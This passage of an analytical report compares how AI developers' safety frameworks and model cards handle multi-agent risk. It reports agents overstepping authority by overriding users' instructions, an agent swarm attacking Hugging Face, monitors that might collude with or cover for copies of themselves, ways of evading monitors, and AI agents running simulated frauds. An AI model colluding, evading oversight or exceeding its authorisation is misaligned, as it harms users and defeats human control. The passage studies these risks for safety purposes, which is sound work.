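Users also wouldn't always want a truce. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. But in several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the losers abandoned their users' instructions, though nobody had authorised the agents to settle the matter this way. A better measure for a system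 card would be how much damage the agents did and whether they asked a person before any of them gave way.

Opus 4.8 also fought with other agents, although Anthropic had removed the business training it blamed for misconduct in Opus 4.7. In one run, an Opus 4.8 agent later admitted that it had behaved badly and its peers had not. The model's good behavior in Vending-Bench therefore did not reliably predict how it would treat other agents in a different setting.

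Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents automatically produces coordination. Its results support this only in part. Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, did best at detecting lies, pooling information and making peace. But Sonnet 5 shared code well, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had described in May as its most capable model, did not. Greater ability also let the Mythos models take forceful action faster.

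### Do the cards test groups?

On 26 August, Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, claimed that the only multi-agent evaluations in system cards were some basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card and Vending-Bench Arena. He is wrong about capability evaluations. The Opus 5 tests largely repeat those run on the same two benchmarks for Opus 4.8 two months earlier. Anthropic had also reported on orchestrators and subagents for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and later for Opus 4.6.

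He is much closer to the truth about behaviour, which the later cards may even cover less than the earlier ones did. Capability tests of agent teams have become routine, but the Opus 5 card of 24 July 2026 has no section on Vending-Bench or on testing by Andon Labs. It also has no section on whether Claude favours its own work when grading, although the cards for Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8 all had one.

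The August experiments came too late for the Opus 5 card, but Anthropic could repeat several of them for each new model with little redesign. It has already run the conflict and hidden-information tests on several models, with a fixed number of runs for each. Repeating these tests would make results available before a release, but they would count as tracking the risk only if Anthropic also decided in advance how it would respond to the results.

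Anderson's claim also leaves out the kind of interaction that matters most to Anthropic's risk ratings, in which one AI system tests another. A version of Opus 4.5 without safety training conducted and scored about 2,400 investigations of Opus 4.6's behaviour. In a separate exercise, Anthropic had 20 auditing agents work in parallel, pooled their findings, asked a model for 20 new lines of inquiry and repeated the process about 50 times. These audits inform the alignment assessment, which Anthropic cites when it rates the risk. However, they mainly test the audited model rather than how it and the auditors affect each other.

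Anthropic has since made the auditing less dependent on a single model. For Opus 4.8, two models each investigated about 1,300 scenarios, and both scored every investigation. The research organisation Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute also ran a public audit tool called Petri, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges.

Opus 4.8 could easily tell fully simulated audits from real work, probably because text written by a language model has a recognisable style. Anthropic found this concerning. When it built audits from real coding sessions, the model had more difficulty distinguishing them from ordinary use.

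Meridian Labs and the Institute searched the Petri audit's results for attempts to compromise AI safety measures and found only one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour by Opus 4.8. Another AI system had started the misconduct, and Opus 4.8 followed its instructions to join in. Anthropic notes that the model did not act on its own initiative, which is more reassuring about an agent working alone than about agents working in a group. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, an OpenAI agent that had paused over its doubts resumed when another agent told it to go ahead.

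## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Gemini model cards

Researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, have argued that a group of AI agents could become dangerous even if none of its members is. The company has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024, but little of this thinking appears in them. Google DeepMind has a serious argument for leaving many multi-agent harms aside, though it covers fewer cases than it first seems to.

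### Four versions

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds *critical capability levels*. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. It then runs "early warning evaluations", which should raise an alert before a model reaches the level. Under the framework's current version, an internal body must review a written safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before Google DeepMind may release a model that has reached a level.

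| Version | Words closest to several AI systems acting together | Role in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents" | Part of a critical capability level for autonomy |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "AI systems purposefully undermine human control over AI systems" | Definition of deceptive alignment |
| 3.0, September 2025 | "systems of models integrated with workflows" | Reason not to recommend stricter protection against theft |
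| 3.1, April 2026 | "misalignment, misuse and structural risks" | Dangers that grow as AI becomes able to speed up AI research |

None of the four versions contains "multi-agent", "subagent", "swarm" or any form of "collude". Where "coordinated" appears, it describes organisations sharing information about risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, discusses systems of models in a passage on security. The company expects AI to speed up research through many models built into its working methods, so a thief who took only one model's weights (the numbers that define it) would gain less. This point about theft is sensible, and it is also a good reason to test systems of models. One threshold does this indirectly. A model reaches the first level for AI research if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, whether one agent or many produced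 the acceleration. Google DeepMind can judge this from its own research progress.

The cybersecurity level depends much more on tests before release, so the abilities of a team of agents count only if someone tests such a team. Google DeepMind commits to using "appropriate scaffolding" and to assessing the systems people will probably build with the model. Those systems could include an orchestrator with subagents, but the framework doesn't require testing one.

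### From autonomy to stealth

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came closest to a multi-agent threshold in version 1.0. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself. The company worried that people might misuse such a model but did not discuss how the copies might affect one another. The company removed the level in version 2.0, explaining that a new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk.

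That section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had two levels. At level 1, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The remedy was an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind proposed to check monitors through "control evaluations", in which testers try to get harmful behaviour past the safeguards. A model would reach level 2 once its monitor could no longer pass these evaluations, and Google DeepMind was still looking for a remedy for that level.

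Collusion would have fitted well in this section. If a monitor covered for the agent it was watching, it would fail the control evaluation, and the model would reach level 2 without becoming any stealthier itself. But Google DeepMind weakened the section in version 3.0. It kept both levels but called them "illustrative only", attached no criteria for accepting the risk and dropped the passage on control evaluations. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) report in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company instead extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research levels, partly because such models would probably help to develop and deploy other AI.

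Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made level 1 a *tracked capability level*, a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches this level, called "Stealth and Situational Awareness", Google DeepMind will now periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including the risk from sensitive internal work such as automating AI research, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. Version 3.1 also removed level 2, so the framework no longer has a threshold for the point at which monitoring fails.

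Google DeepMind has developed tests for stealth and situational awareness. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* argues that a model that fails these tests is very likely unable to scheme successfully in real use, and applies this argument to Gemini models. However, the amount of stealth a model needs depends on what is monitoring it. An agent that is poor at stealth might still get away with sabotage if its monitor is another copy of the same model that chooses not to report it.

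A staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomes the earlier threshold and calls the stealth level arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but finds its definition vague and cannot tell which tests would decide whether a model has reached it.

### What a finding about a group could change

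Suppose Google DeepMind discovered that Gemini monitors failed to report 3% of the sabotage they noticed by other copies of the model. If the model were below every threshold, its risk would still count as acceptable under version 3.1. If it had reached the stealth level, Google DeepMind could not easily argue that it was very unlikely to have the tendencies that make misalignment dangerous, and the assessment may consider a model's propensities as well as its abilities. Google DeepMind might strengthen the monitor or restrict internal use, but it has not set a rate of unreported sabotage that would require it to act.

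At the stealth level, Google DeepMind requires adequate safeguards for external releases and high-risk internal use, but not for "further development". That category might well include an internal test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

It is also unclear who would approve Google DeepMind's response to an alert. In version 2.0 of the framework, the company named three councils that might do so. In version 3.1 it refers only to "the appropriate governance function", and the GovAI reviewer complains that readers can't tell who has the power to block a deployment.

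### Why Google DeepMind set structural risks aside

Google DeepMind explained its wider approach in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, discuss how to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of tasks people can. They describe four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm.
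- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: harm arises from "multi-agent dynamics" among people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues address only misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes. They leave out structural risks because these often need individual solutions, and because a developer can rarely create the norms or institutions those solutions require.

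For example, suppose everyone's AI assistant reserves tables at three restaurants for Saturday night and cancels two at the last minute. Each assistant serves its user well, but two thirds of the reserved tables go empty, and some people can't get a table. Google could train Gemini to reserve only one table, but its users would lose out to people with other assistants, and the restaurants would hardly notice. If booking sites charged a deposit, they would solve the problem for every assistant.

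A capability threshold would be useless here, because the ability to book a table is not dangerous. The same reasoning applies to more serious harms, such as a financial crash in which many banks follow similar AI advice. If only one developer restricted its model, the banks could switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind warns in the framework that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them.

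Shah and colleagues think technical research is still relevant to such problems. If developers learn to train models to pursue any chosen aim, governments will be able to set rules for how AI systems behave and expect the systems to follow them.

### What counts as one system?

The argument works less well for agents that a single company controls. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, changing one of the hundreds of agents would have made almost no difference, so the attack was a structural harm if "one system" means one running agent. But OpenAI could have prevented the attack with better containment, so it was mainly a case of misalignment if "one system" means a model and its surroundings.

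The broader meaning seems more sensible, because a developer can retrain or contain all its agents together. It would also put collusion between a Gemini agent and a Gemini monitor within the scope of the April 2025 paper. Such collusion would be a serious problem for the paper's approach, because Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to become too capable for people to supervise alone and plan to use AI for much of the oversight.

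A developer can measure its own contribution to a structural problem even if it can't solve the problem. If Google told booking sites how often its agents made reservations that weren't meant to be kept, the sites could more easily choose a sensible deposit. The need for new institutions is a good reason not to make Google DeepMind responsible for fixing the whole problem, but it doesn't justify testing and reporting nothing.

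### General intelligence from many specialists

Eight months later, another group at Google DeepMind treated interacting agents as central to AI safety. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent, which they call "patchwork AGI". They think economics will encourage this, because the best models are too expensive for most tasks and businesses will often prefer cheaper specialists.

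In one of their examples, an orchestrator needs a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse trends. The orchestrator then combines the results. Suppose that each of these four agents does its own step correctly 95% of the time but would do any of the other steps correctly only 20% of the time. If success at each step is independent, the chances of a correct report are

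one agent alone: 0.95 × 0.20³ ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%;

all four together: 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, or 81%.

If four companies had made the agents, each could test its own agent and correctly conclude that the agent was bad at financial reports. Tomašev and colleagues therefore worry that nobody would immediately recognise a patchwork AGI. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks the most capable groups can complete and how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

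They propose four layers of protection: the design of the market in which agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information through approved channels, and a person might have to check a payment or a piece of code before it affected the real world. Audits and reputations would help agents and their overseers decide which agents to trust.

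*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, explores these markets more broadly. It classifies them by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how freely they connect to the human economy. Agents for a high-risk industry might first have to pass tests in a sealed market, while low-risk industries could skip this step. Without deliberate design, the likely result is a fully permeable market, in which agents take part in the ordinary economy.

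Separation would limit agents' usefulness, because people want agents that can pay bills and send emails, and a person who has to approve every action soon becomes a bottleneck. The evidence that groups greatly outperform their members is mixed. Anthropic's best teams beat single agents on BrowseComp by only a few percentage points, but OpenAI's agents together reached milestones that one of them probably could not have reached alone. Both groups consisted largely of similar agents, so neither case properly tests the idea that different specialists could together produce general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues say their proposals concern a large future network, not today's agents.

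### How much of the research reached the framework

The people who wrote the framework almost certainly knew of these ideas. Sébastien Krier worked on its first two versions, helped write the paper on patchwork AGI, and was a core contributor to the April 2025 paper.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework four months after the paper on patchwork AGI. The framework mentions structural risks five times, always as risks that could get worse if AI can speed up or automate AI research. It doesn't define the term, even in its new glossary. If the term means the same as in the April 2025 paper, which the framework cites for its safeguards, Google DeepMind has acknowledged a kind of risk that it had previously set aside. But the framework has no threshold, test or safeguard specifically for structural risks, and it doesn't include the patchwork AGI paper's proposals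 for agent markets, reputations or tracking the abilities of groups.

One company's safety framework can reasonably leave out market design, but leaving out the abilities of groups of agents is harder to justify, because Google DeepMind could run its existing cybersecurity tests on a single agent and on a team, and compare both results with the threshold. The framework calls for new assessments mainly when the company releases a new model or substantially improves an old one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a better orchestrator could suddenly make a network of existing agents much more capable. If Google released such an orchestrator without changing the underlying model, the framework might not require a new assessment.

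Google also has more influence over norms than most developers. Tomašev and colleagues describe shared communication standards as critical to the emergence of patchwork AGI, and one of their two examples is the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025. Google could use the protocol to promote safety rules, such as requiring agents to identify themselves and record the instructions they give one another. This influence makes it harder to argue that a developer cannot address structural risks.

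Outsiders can't easily tell why Google DeepMind chose some risks and not others. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared company frameworks and found that version 3.0 attributed the choice to "early research" without describing a formal method. In version 3.1 the company mentions internal lists of risks, its own experts and outside research, but gives no criteria. OpenAI's five criteria are open to dispute, but readers can use them to work out why price-fixing by AI agents does not qualify.

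### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind publishes the detailed results of its framework tests in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. On 30 September 2026, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October.

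In that report, Google assesses the critical and tracked levels for AI research and misalignment under the heading "Loss of Control". It then assesses the risks more broadly, listing its key assumptions, and examines the model's alignment, including whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. Google's safeguards include "AI control", which aims to limit the harm a model can do even if its training has failed to make it safe. Shah and colleagues compare this approach to guarding against an untrusted insider.

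Google's most relevant conclusion for teams of agents is that it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. The finding covers the combined effect of whatever agents Google's researchers were using, so it is better evidence about teams than a test of one agent would be. It is weaker evidence about what the same agents could achieve under a better orchestrator.

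## Meta's and xAI's frameworks and model cards

In June 2026 Meta published safety tests of a product in which several agents work together on each answer. Meta compared the group's abilities with the thresholds in its framework, which few developers have done, but it did not test how the agents treated one another. xAI has also sold versions of its Grok models in which several agents work on one question, although its main 2025 model card describes its subject as a single model.

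### Working back from a catastrophe

Meta introduced a method in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 that starts with the disasters it wants to prevent. According to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), the method's results help determine who gets access to a model and whether Meta develops it further. Meta published the second version of the framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026.

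For each catastrophic outcome, Meta writes one or more *threat scenarios* describing how an AI system could help to bring it about. It then lists the abilities and tendencies the system would need, and tests for them. One such outcome is a cheap cyberattack that causes mass casualties or huge financial losses. In the matching scenario, an AI system breaks into an organisation with typical defences at far lower cost than attackers could manage without frontier AI. To do so, it would have to run a whole intrusion without setting off alarms. Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and then tests it on realistic networks.

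A risk must meet four criteria to enter Meta's framework. Meta must be able to trace a causal path to the harm and simulate a scenario along it. The harm must also be catastrophic, impossible to cause in the same way without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Like OpenAI's five similar criteria, these exclude harms that are slow and reversible, which Meta leaves to its other safety processes.

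| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The model would "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario |
| Response to a high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Response to a critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Loss of control | Not a risk domain | A risk domain |

The new test suits groups of agents better. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. If agents from four companies carried out an attack together and any of them could have been replaced, none of the four models would meet that definition. All four could still be "a material factor", which is enough for a substantial contribution. But Meta has made the consequences more flexible, and it can now continue at either level if it shows that safeguards reduce the risk enough.

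### Room for a scenario with many agents

The method does not limit a scenario to one agent. Suppose Meta uses copies of a model to monitor its research agents, and the agents tamper with safety tests of the next model but the monitors do not report it. Meta could simulate this by planting tampering and counting how often the monitors report it. The harm would depend on general-purpose AI and could be very hard to repair if the next model were dangerous and already in use.

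Version 2 has no such scenario, and it does not contain "multi-agent", "subagent" or any form of "collude". "Swarms" appears only in reference to drones and similar machines that an AI system controls. Meta treats these as an emerging risk that needs more research before it can set a threshold.

The closest scenarios concern losing the ability to monitor AI systems, either because a system disables or corrupts its monitors or because it changes its behaviour to evade them. Meta tests for both scenarios by giving a model a main task and a competing side task, and checking whether it can complete both tasks while getting past a monitor.

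In both scenarios, the agent has to defeat its monitor. Like Google DeepMind's stealth level, they do not cover a monitor that chooses not to report what it sees. Meta gives no specific reason for this omission, but says it chose the loss-of-control scenarios for which its threat models are most mature and measurable.

Meta says that when it tests models, it may explore risks that arise "in combination with other models, through task decomposition", but it does not commit to doing so. Such risks would include attacks like the GTG-1002 group's espionage campaign, which used Claude.

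The framework also sets numerical limits on what a model tends to do, which would be useful for measuring collusion. Meta's example limits apply once a model can complete software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, or carry out a malicious side task undetected when nobody is monitoring it. The model must score at least 40% for honesty on MASK, which tests whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and may misbehave in at most 50% of cases on a test of misaligned agents. Meta could set a similar limit on how often a monitor fails to report a copy of itself.

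The existing limits are loose. All five models in a comparison Meta published in June would meet the honesty limit, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.1%. Meta calls the limits illustrative and says it may revise them.

### A product made of several agents

Meta launched its Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026 and advertised "multi-agent orchestration" in *Introducing Muse Spark*. Two months later it released Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode of the Meta AI chat service that uses several agents and much more computation to answer hard questions.

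This mode probably received its own safety report because Meta commits in its framework to publishing a new report when a change to a released model, such as agent scaffolding, materially increases the model's dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's framework might not require a new assessment in that case.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) says the company evaluated the product as "a single model configuration", meaning it tested the answers of the whole group of agents. The report does not specify how many agents take part or what information they exchange.

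| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark Contemplating |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 55.7% | 60.9% |
| Solving problems in molecular biology | 54.4% | 52.0% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Refusing dangerous biology questions | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | 82.5% |

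The group did somewhat better on most of the biology tests and worse on one. Before safeguards, Meta could not rule out that either Muse Spark or Contemplating posed a high chemical and biological risk. It rated the risk after safeguards "moderate or lower" and released the product.

The fall in refusals may matter more than the gains in knowledge, even though it looks small. The refusal test has 501 questions, so the number answered rose from about 10 to about 23. The refusal rate is still far above the 80% that Meta gives as an example of an acceptable minimum. Meta doesn't explain the fall. An orchestrator might have split dangerous questions into parts that looked harmless to the agents answering them, but longer reasoning or different instructions could also be responsible.

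#### Hacking on a fixed budget

The chat service does not give Contemplating the tools it would need for hacking, but Meta tested whether the multi-agent design would help if it did. Meta compared repeated independent attempts by Muse Spark with a design similar to Contemplating's, which runs several attempts in parallel. It tested both on some of its hardest hacking challenges, with budgets of $10 to $500 per challenge. The independent attempts succeeded more often at every budget.

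Hacking challenges favour independent attempts because the attacker has to find a hidden piece of text, which makes success easy to recognise. For example, if one $10 attempt succeeds 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts cost $500 and have a 92% chance of at least one success. A group that spends part of its budget comparing and combining answers can afford fewer attempts. Comparing answers is more useful when it is hard to tell which one is right, as with a difficult biology question.

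This is one of the better team tests a developer has published, because Meta kept the cost equal and related the result to an existing threshold. Meta concluded that its earlier results for Muse Spark were already a conservative upper bound on what Contemplating could do with hacking tools. That conclusion seems reasonable for this design, but it applies much less to agents that work for days and build on one another's discoveries, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face five weeks later.

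#### What the group's answers don't reveal

Testing the whole product is a sensible way to measure what a user could get from it, but it reveals little about what happens between the agents. If Contemplating gives a dishonest answer, one agent may have invented a fact that the others accepted, or the agent that wrote the final answer may have ignored a correct objection. The score would be the same in both cases, although the two faults need different remedies.

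Meta suggests that the lower honesty score could come from the instructions Meta AI gives the model, since Meta tested Contemplating inside the product. The company could check this fairly easily by giving one Muse Spark agent the same instructions. If that agent scored about 89%, the instructions would be an unlikely cause, and the most likely causes would be the group of agents or its longer reasoning. If it scored about 82%, the group would probably not be the cause.

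Meta's test for deliberate underperformance has a similar problem. When Meta threatened to discontinue the model, the model refused many more questions, and its refusal rate on questions about human pathogens rose from 2.1% to 55.9%. Meta read the model's reasoning and found that the model was treating the prompts as attempts to get around its safeguards. Meta saw no sign of a plan to hide abilities. But in a group, each agent has its own reasoning, and Meta doesn't say whether it read every agent's reasoning or only that of the agent that produced the answer.

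Meta did not repeat its tests of whether a model can evade or disable monitors, explaining that Contemplating has no access to the tools such behaviour would require. That is a good reason for a chat product, but Meta did not explain why it had not tested how the agents influence, mislead or correct one another. It measured the group's abilities against a tracked risk but did not acknowledge that agents within the group might collude.

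### From a chat service to agents for everyone

In July 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in Meta AI and through a service that lets outside developers connect the model to tools and write their own scaffolding. Developers could therefore build groups of agents that Meta had never seen. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) treats the added risk from this service as an upper bound on the added risk from all of Meta's uses of the model.

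The new model passed two of four stealth tests, up from one for its predecessor, and its situational awareness score rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test of misaligned agents fell from 47.7%, just below Meta's example limit, to 1.1%. The model seems to have become better at hiding misconduct but much less likely to engage in it. Meta kept its loss-of-control rating at "moderate or lower", although for the first time in this series it could not rule out a high cybersecurity risk before safeguards.

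The Muse Spark 1.1 report also has a section on "Attractor States in Self-Conversation", the states that a model's conversations with itself tend to drift towards. Anthropic examined the same subject in 2025 by connecting two copies of Claude. Meta's section is in a chapter on model behaviour, separate from the chapter that compares the model with the framework's thresholds. The framework has no threshold for such drift, so it prescribes no response to a worrying result.

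Interactions between different users' agents may soon matter more to Meta than interactions within one product. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a stronger series of models in October, designed partly for personal agents, and repeated the company's aim of bringing "personal superintelligence" to the billions of people who use its products. Meta says Muse Wonder checks with its user before taking important actions. This helps when an agent is about to do something its user would reject, but it does not address structural harms such as mass restaurant bookings. These harms are usually gradual or reversible, so they would fall outside Meta's framework even if they became very common.

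### Grok as one model and as several agents

xAI, which develops Grok, published a draft Risk Management Framework in February 2025 and a new version on 20 August that year. It divides the dangers into malicious use by people and loss of control over AI systems. Like Meta, it sets numerical limits on some tendencies, such as dishonesty. These limits are valuable because outsiders can compare them with the results in a model card.

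The *Grok 4 model card* (2025), issued on the same day as xAI's August framework, sorts the behaviours it measures into three groups: potential for abuse, concerning propensities, and abilities that can be used for good or harm. xAI reasons from scenarios, much as Meta does. For example, terrorists trying to make chemical weapons would need a model with advanced scientific knowledge, while a rogue AI stealing its own weights would need to manipulate people and hack computers.

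The rogue AI in this example acts alone against people and machines. A rogue AI might also get help from another agent, perhaps one that already has access to the weights. A test of this would fit xAI's categories, since a willingness to help another AI system escape would be a concerning propensity.

xAI says that the card focuses on "the Grok 4 model", which it offers in consumer applications and to businesses. This description does not show that xAI evaluated a group of agents, and results for one agent can't simply be applied to a version of Grok that uses several.

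A limit on dishonesty shows why. Suppose that each of four agents gives a false answer 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the product reports a falsehood whenever at least one agent does, its rate is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, or 34%.

If it reports a falsehood only when at least three of the four agents agree on it, the rate is about 0.4%. The same agents could therefore fall well below a 20% limit or far exceed it, depending on how the product combines their answers. Correlated errors would bring both figures closer to 10%. Meta's lower honesty score for Contemplating is another reason to test the finished product, although its instructions may have caused the difference.

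xAI concluded in its *Grok 4 Fast model card* (September 2025) that the model, with its safeguards, presented "a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". To support the same conclusion about a multi-agent version, xAI would need to run its tests on the group of agents as customers use it. It would also need to examine the messages between the agents, because some could deceive others even if the group's final answer was truthful.

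## Shanghai AI Laboratory's collusion tests and the frameworks of other developers

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory named collusion between AI agents as one of seven severe risks and tested 18 models for it. It published detailed results but decided not to set a threshold for unacceptable collusion, and its next report has no section on the subject. Other developers' frameworks rarely list collusion or other interactions between agents among their main risks.

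### Green, yellow and red

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a framework the lab wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework has a red line, which marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line, which gives early warning of it. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone, where its developer can deploy it as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and restrict deployment. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

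The lab places the lines by considering where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities the harm requires. For self-replication, for example, it gave each model a safety score and proposed an early warning for scores below 0.4. Several of Alibaba's Qwen models scored below that threshold. No model crossed a red line for any risk, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion.

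The 18 models came from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. None was the lab's own, so a yellow rating is only advice to the companies that made them.

### Ten fraudsters and a hundred users

To test for collusion, the lab simulated a social network whose members were all AI agents. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B played 100 ordinary users. The model under test played ten fraudsters, whom the lab told to make as much money as they could from scams.

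Each scam began with a public post. An interested user moved to private messages, where a fraudster built trust and then asked for a money transfer. The fraudsters could see what their accomplices were doing, message them privately and choose whether to help. The lab prepared 140 posts, five for each of 28 types of fraud.

The lab defines collusion as secret collaboration between two or more agents to get around the rules or aims of a system's designer, in a way that harms other people. The collaboration can be explicit, through messages, or tacit, through observation and imitation. The lab's two measures are the share of ordinary users who lost money and the share of private conversations with users that ended in fraud. Neither measures collaboration, because ten agents that ignored one another could score high on both if each was good at fraud.

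| Model playing the fraudsters | Users defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 17% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 11% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 0% |
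| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 was far ahead of the other models at fraud. In an example the lab published, a lead agent directed accomplices who posed as relatives or authority figures to make a post more credible. Other agents judged how much a victim trusted them and suggested what to try next. Some R1 agents designed a phishing website, although the lab had told them to produce only text. The Llama and Qwen-2.5 agents never completed a fraud in private, and their few victims sent money directly in response to a public post.

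The lab concluded that more capable models have more potential for collusion. This fits the weakest models, which could barely run a scam, but it doesn't explain the differences among the stronger ones. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on both of the lab's tests of agent skills, yet it defrauded no more users than Mistral's much weaker model. A model's willingness to collude probably matters at least as much as its capability. The lab found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to post a lure or join a scam when the harm was obvious. With reasoning switched on, it still had more victims than any model except R1, so the refusals didn't protect users much.

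Small differences in the table mean little, because each percentage point is one simulated user. In a separate experiment with the same number of agents, DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 13% of users after 50 steps and 18% after 100, compared with 11% in the main results.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents would turn against the people they work for. The lab gave all ten fraudsters a criminal goal and let them choose only how to pursue it. The experiment therefore mainly tests misuse, and it is a weak basis for predicting whether a monitor would cover for another copy of itself.

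### What cooperation added

The lab isolated the effect of collusion in a further test, in which it ran DeepSeek-R1 with and without the ability to share information and coordinate. With cooperation, the fraudsters reached 41% of users and succeeded in 60.2% of conversations. Without it, they reached 17% and succeeded in 35%. Cooperation therefore multiplied

the number of victims by 41 ÷ 17 ≈ 2.4;

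the success rate of a conversation by 60.2 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.7.

The number of victims rose by more than the success rate, so cooperation probably also helped the fraudsters draw in more users. The same model played the fraudsters in both cases and only their ability to work together changed, so a developer that tested R1's agents separately would have badly underestimated the damage they could do as a group.

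The lab made this comparison for only one model and gave one figure for each setting, without a margin of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agents, which could cooperate, defrauded 17% of users, the same share as R1's agents did without cooperating. The published figures don't show whether cooperation helped the Claude agents or they were simply persuasive on their own.

A larger group of fraudsters defrauded a smaller share of users. In the lab's DeepSeek-V3 test with 100 fraudsters and 1,000 users, the fraudsters had defrauded 7.4% of users after 50 steps, compared with 13% for the smaller group. After 100 steps the gap had narrowed, with 16.5% defrauded against 18%. This may be because fraudsters have to win over each victim individually. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, when one of OpenAI's agents found a way in, hundreds of others could use it immediately.

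### Why collusion got no zone

The collusion test is the only one in the July 2025 report without a zone. The lab entered "N/A" and explained that collusion is a *systemic risk*, which depends on people and society as well as on the model, so a threshold based on a model's abilities would capture only part of it.

This argument has some merit. A bank that delayed large transfers to strangers could stop many of these scams, whichever model the fraudsters used. It is also unclear how gullible an Alibaba model is compared with a person. But the lab assigned a zone to persuasion, which depends on the listener too. It could likewise have set a limit on how much cooperation multiplies the harm. That ratio would depend less on how gullible the simulated users are, because they are the same with and without cooperation.

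The lab's safety score for collusion is one minus the share of users defrauded, and even DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.59. Reusing the self-replication threshold of 0.4 would not have worked, because a model would have had to defraud more than 60 of the 100 users to trigger a warning.

The lab therefore measured collusion but did not track it. Three months earlier, OpenAI had similarly put collusion with monitors in a research category that has no threshold. The price-fixing that Anthropic reported from Vending-Bench also had no set consequence.

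### What became of the tests

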